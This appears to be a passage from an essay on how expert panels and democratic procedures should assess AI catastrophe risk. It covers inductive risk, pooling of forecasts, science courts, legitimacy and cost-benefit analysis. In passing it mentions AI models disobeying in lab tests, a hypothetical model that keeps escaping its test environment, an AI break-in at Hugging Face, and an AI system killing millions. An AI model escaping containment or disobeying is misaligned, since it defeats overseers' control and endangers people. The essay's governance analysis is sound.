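### How values get into an estimate

Work is harder to divide between experts and the public when the experts' part includes political choices, and Fjørtoft (2023) argues in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that it nearly always does. He applies an old argument from the philosophy of science to unelected bodies such as central banks and EU agencies. Evidence never guarantees that a hypothesis is true, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be wrong. With the same evidence, guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely.

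A web company testing whether a red button gets more clicks than a blue one can accept weak evidence, since little happens if it is wrong. Scientists deciding whether a food additive is safe will want much stronger evidence, because they would rather reject a harmless additive than approve a poisonous one. They can't determine from the data how much worse one mistake is than the other. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim inductive risk. Because these errors have consequences, value judgements are part of the science.

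In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A panel that reports a probability of 5 per cent and lets a legislature choose the threshold seems to follow his advice. Fjørtoft objects that scientists are often uncertain about the probability itself, and that deciding how to handle this uncertainty takes another value judgement. Fjørtoft also points out that scientists make choices before they reach a number, about which data to trust, which method to use and what to assume. An AI panel, for instance, would have to decide whether a model's disobedience in a contrived laboratory test is good evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Its decision would change the estimate, and a mistake either way could have serious consequences.

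He then argues that the more inductive risk an unelected body runs, the more input from democratic values it needs to be legitimate. Inductive risk grows with the chance of error and with the harm an error would do, and a body that can act does more harm when it errs than one that only advises.

Agencies that apply well-established science to narrow questions are at the low end, and may need little more than openness about their value judgements. Central banks are probably in the middle. The usual argument for their independence relies on a theory that low inflation does not reduce employment in the long run. If the theory is wrong, one estimate is that a target of zero inflation would put 2.3 million Americans out of work. Frontex, the EU's border agency, is at the high end, because its analysts make very uncertain assessments of migration that can lead to action against migrants. A body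 whose finding could halt the training of an AI model would be even higher, because its estimates would be as uncertain as any official estimate and an error in one direction could kill a great many people.

Fjørtoft accepts that experts should often make such grave decisions independently of elected politicians, but he denies that they can make them without values. On his account, values help determine how much evidence is enough, but not what the evidence shows.

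Those values should come from the public. Following the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, he suggests that opinion surveys or deliberative forums could identify them, and that someone may filter out racist values and correct values that depend on false factual beliefs. For AI, correcting values in this way would reopen the original dispute. A person who cares little about AI safety because she thinks the risk is negligible has a value that depends on a factual belief, and nobody can yet show that the belief is false.

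### Three forecasts and one threshold

Many assessments end by combining several estimates into one, and the choice of method can change the outcome. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, and a rule takes effect if the panel's figure reaches 2 per cent. The mean is 3.7 per cent, so the rule applies. The median and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) are both 1 per cent, so under either of those methods it doesn't.

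The three methods also give influence to different people:

| Method | The three forecasts | If the lowest falls to one in a million | If the highest rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Under the mean, the most worried expert has nearly all the influence, because an estimate of 6 per cent or more triggers the rule even if both colleagues say zero. Under the geometric mean, a very low estimate can pull the result down almost without limit. Using the median amounts to a majority vote on whether the risk is above 2 per cent.

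Whether a panel should combine its forecasts by mean or median depends on its assumptions about the experts, and not on mathematics alone. If each expert is equally likely to have the correct probability, the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean, by the same reasoning that Ord and colleagues applied to the collider reports. But a panel has reason to prefer the median if it thinks that extreme answers are usually mistakes, or that members will exaggerate to get their way. The choice also involves inductive risk in Fjørtoft's sense, because with these forecasts using the mean makes an unnecessary rule more likely, while using the median makes a missed catastrophe more likely.

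If the rule would certainly prevent the catastrophe, a trigger of 2 per cent treats the catastrophe as 50 times as bad as the cost of the rule, because the expected harm equals that cost when the probability is 1 in 50. A legislature that chose 2 per cent for this reason, and thought the experts equally credible, would be dismayed to learn that the panel had used the median and not triggered the rule.

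The extinction tournament's organisers reported medians. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, but a quarter of them said 12 per cent or more, so their mean must have been at least about 3.8 per cent. Because the pooling method can decide whether a forecast crosses a threshold, a legislature should fix both before the forecasts arrive. The panel should also publish each member's estimate so that anyone can redo the calculation.

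### Definitions, citizen juries and ideal discussions

Public deliberation about every judgement in a risk assessment would leave scientists little time for research. Cairns's *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem* proposes limiting public deliberation to definitions, and uses the 2009 swine flu outbreak to show why they matter. The World Health Organization's guidelines had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". The organisation removed that wording in May 2009 and declared swine flu a pandemic in June, which called for governments to activate their emergency plans. The disease turned out to be mild overall. The Council of Europe complained that governments had written those plans with the earlier meaning in mind. The organisation replied that it had changed a description, not a definition. The decision to declare a pandemic lay with its director-general,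 advised by a committee of 15 experts who met behind closed doors.

Cairns wants the public and experts to divide the work as legislatures and courts do. A legislature defines a crime, and a court weighs the evidence in each case without holding a vote. The public would define what counts as a pandemic, and experts would decide whether an outbreak qualifies and which errors to risk in that judgment. An AI panel needs a settled definition of catastrophe at least as much as those experts need one of a pandemic.

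But definitions alone are not enough for AI. Even if the three experts in the example agreed on what a catastrophe is, the result would still depend on the pooling method. The public's list therefore needs to include at least the definition, the threshold and the pooling method.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has designed a "science court" in which ordinary citizens judge such matters. As Cairns describes it, experts argue before a jury for different ways of settling a value judgement within the science. The jurors, a representative sample of citizens, question the experts, deliberate and state the outcome they prefer. Pamuk chose this format because she thinks laypeople lack the knowledge and vocabulary to outwit experts in an ordinary discussion. In a court, each expert has an opponent who can expose a weak argument.

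A science court could be a good way to decide between the mean and the median. One expert would explain why the most worried forecaster shouldn't be able to trigger a rule alone, and another why it's reckless to ignore her. A juror doesn't need to know any computer science to follow that. Random selection is also a good answer to Estlund's "why them and not me?", since it doesn't imply that the jurors are wiser than anyone else. A science court would be less suitable for producing the probability itself, since the public's answers in the extinction tournament's survey depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

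In the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science, by contrast, legitimate choices are those that people would reach by deliberating under ideal conditions. Cairns sets this ideal aside because critics doubt that a hypothetical discussion can guide anyone's decisions. The doubt seems justified for AI, since Affirmers and Deniers would each expect the ideal discussion to end in agreement with them. The ideal is more useful for criticism. For example, it is hard to imagine a fair and well-informed discussion in which everybody agreed to let the company selling a model choose the acceptable level of risk. Cerovac cites Kitcher for a more practical idea, that citizens deliberate as equals about basic values while experts devise policies to promote them, and thinks it fits Estlund's theory.

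### A sound process with a disastrous result

Suppose a legislature and a panel did all of this. The panel reported 0.5 per cent, below the 2 per cent threshold, so no rule took effect, and an AI system then killed a hundred million people. Estlund's theory seems to imply that the decision was legitimate because it came from the right kind of procedure, which survivors may find absurd.

In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter (2023) abandons her earlier view that democracy is the only possible source of legitimacy, partly because of how democracies have dealt with climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. She still accepts that a mistaken decision can be legitimate if democracy makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives or has other merits that make up for them. But she now thinks that failing to take the measures necessary to protect people from potentially catastrophic outcomes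 is "a distinct source of illegitimacy". A government could therefore follow every democratic rule and still make an illegitimate decision.

Peter's claim is much more plausible if "necessary" means necessary on the evidence available at the time than if it means necessary as events turned out. On the second reading, any decision that missed a disaster was illegitimate, however careful the procedure behind it, and nobody could know whether a decision was legitimate until much later. That would make legitimacy depend on correct results, which is the view Estlund set out to replace. The abstract of Peter's book supports the first reading, since on its account legitimacy depends partly on whether decision-makers take notice of the evidence about what they ought to do.

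On that reading, the decision's legitimacy depends on whether the panel or the legislature disregarded evidence, and the hundred million deaths don't by themselves make it illegitimate. If testers reported that the model kept escaping from its test environment and officials filed the reports unread, Peter's charge is justified. Estlund could agree, since a jury that sleeps through the testimony has no authority either. If the evidence was mixed and the panel weighed it carefully, the charge is much weaker.

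Another account of the book supports this. Hollebrandse (2025), in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, writes that Peter gives legitimacy two grounds. One is cognitive political authority, the ability to identify the right decision, and the other applies only where nobody has that ability. Testers plausibly have it when the question is whether a model can break into a computer network. It is hard to say who has it when the question is the chance of extinction, since experts' estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

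*Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, a reply to Peter, defends the opposite starting point. It argues that legitimacy can come from what citizens will, and rejects her charge that this makes legitimacy arbitrary.

Even on the weaker reading, Peter identifies a problem with the comparison to juries. A justice system tries thousands of cases, so its mistakes are a small share of its verdicts, and an appeal can free someone wrongly convicted. A verdict on catastrophe may come only once, and it cannot be corrected after an extinction. Estlund's tolerance for errors that are "not too great" makes little sense for an error of that size.

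A procedure could allow for this by treating the two errors differently. A mistaken halt also does harm, since delaying useful technology may deprive people of cures, but a regulator can lift it. So a minority of the panel, say a third, could have the power to order a short pause while the whole panel looks for more evidence. The pause should end automatically unless new evidence turns up, because Europe's provisional ban on hormones shows how long a temporary measure can last. The sceptical developer would dislike this, but she could accept it more easily than an indefinite halt based on one expert's estimate of 10 per cent.

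### Rules worth having at every estimate

A government could avoid much of the trouble by adopting only rules that are worth having whichever estimate is right. Shulman and Thornley come close to this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where they remark that their argument often requires only that the risk exceed some low value. They apply the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety to a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Together the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and Shulman and Thornley expect them to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

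They calculate that if at least five billion of the world's nine billion people die in such an event, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test.

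The AI measures in this set are research on safety and governance, which the two authors think might cost up to $10 billion. On their figures, that spending pays for itself if it cuts the ten-year risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. A developer who puts the ten-year risk of an AI disaster on this scale at 0.05 per cent should support the research if it would remove 3 per cent of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, removing 0.03 per cent of it is enough. Each can decide to support the research without accepting the other's estimate or anyone's procedure.

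For some dangers, governments needn't estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley note that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk of another by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. AI has no comparable century of records, but the break-in at Hugging Face gives governments a reason to demand better containment of AI agents, whatever anyone thinks about extinction.

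The approach fails for expensive rules. Suppose halting the training of the largest models for a decade cost the United States $1 trillion. On the same figures, the halt would have to cut the risk by about 0.155 percentage points to be worth the cost. That is about 3 per cent of the risk for the person who estimates it at 5 per cent. For the developer, it is three times the total risk she estimates, so she should reject the halt even if it would eliminate the risk.

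Even this result depends on a political choice, because the calculation counts only American lives. If it counted all eight billion people at the same value per life, and the cost stayed the same, the halt would have to remove only about an eighth of the danger the developer estimates. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting foreigners. If a government counts them, many more rules will be justified across the range of estimates.

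Someone also has to decide where the range ends. If it includes the figure of one in 30 million from the tournament's survey, even the $10 billion of research fails the test. Leaving that figure out means deciding whose estimates count, which is a smaller version of the question about qualified views. This version is easier to answer because the two sides need to agree only on the ends of the range and can still disagree about everything between them.

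People with high risk estimates will accept rules of this kind but think them badly inadequate. If the danger is 10 per cent, a government that stops at research grants and reporting duties has arguably failed to protect its citizens, in the way Peter condemns. Still, it should adopt the less burdensome rules first, because they need no agreed estimate and can produce evidence that both sides will recognise. For more burdensome rules, it would still need a panel, a threshold and a pooling method that the sceptical developer has no good reason to reject.
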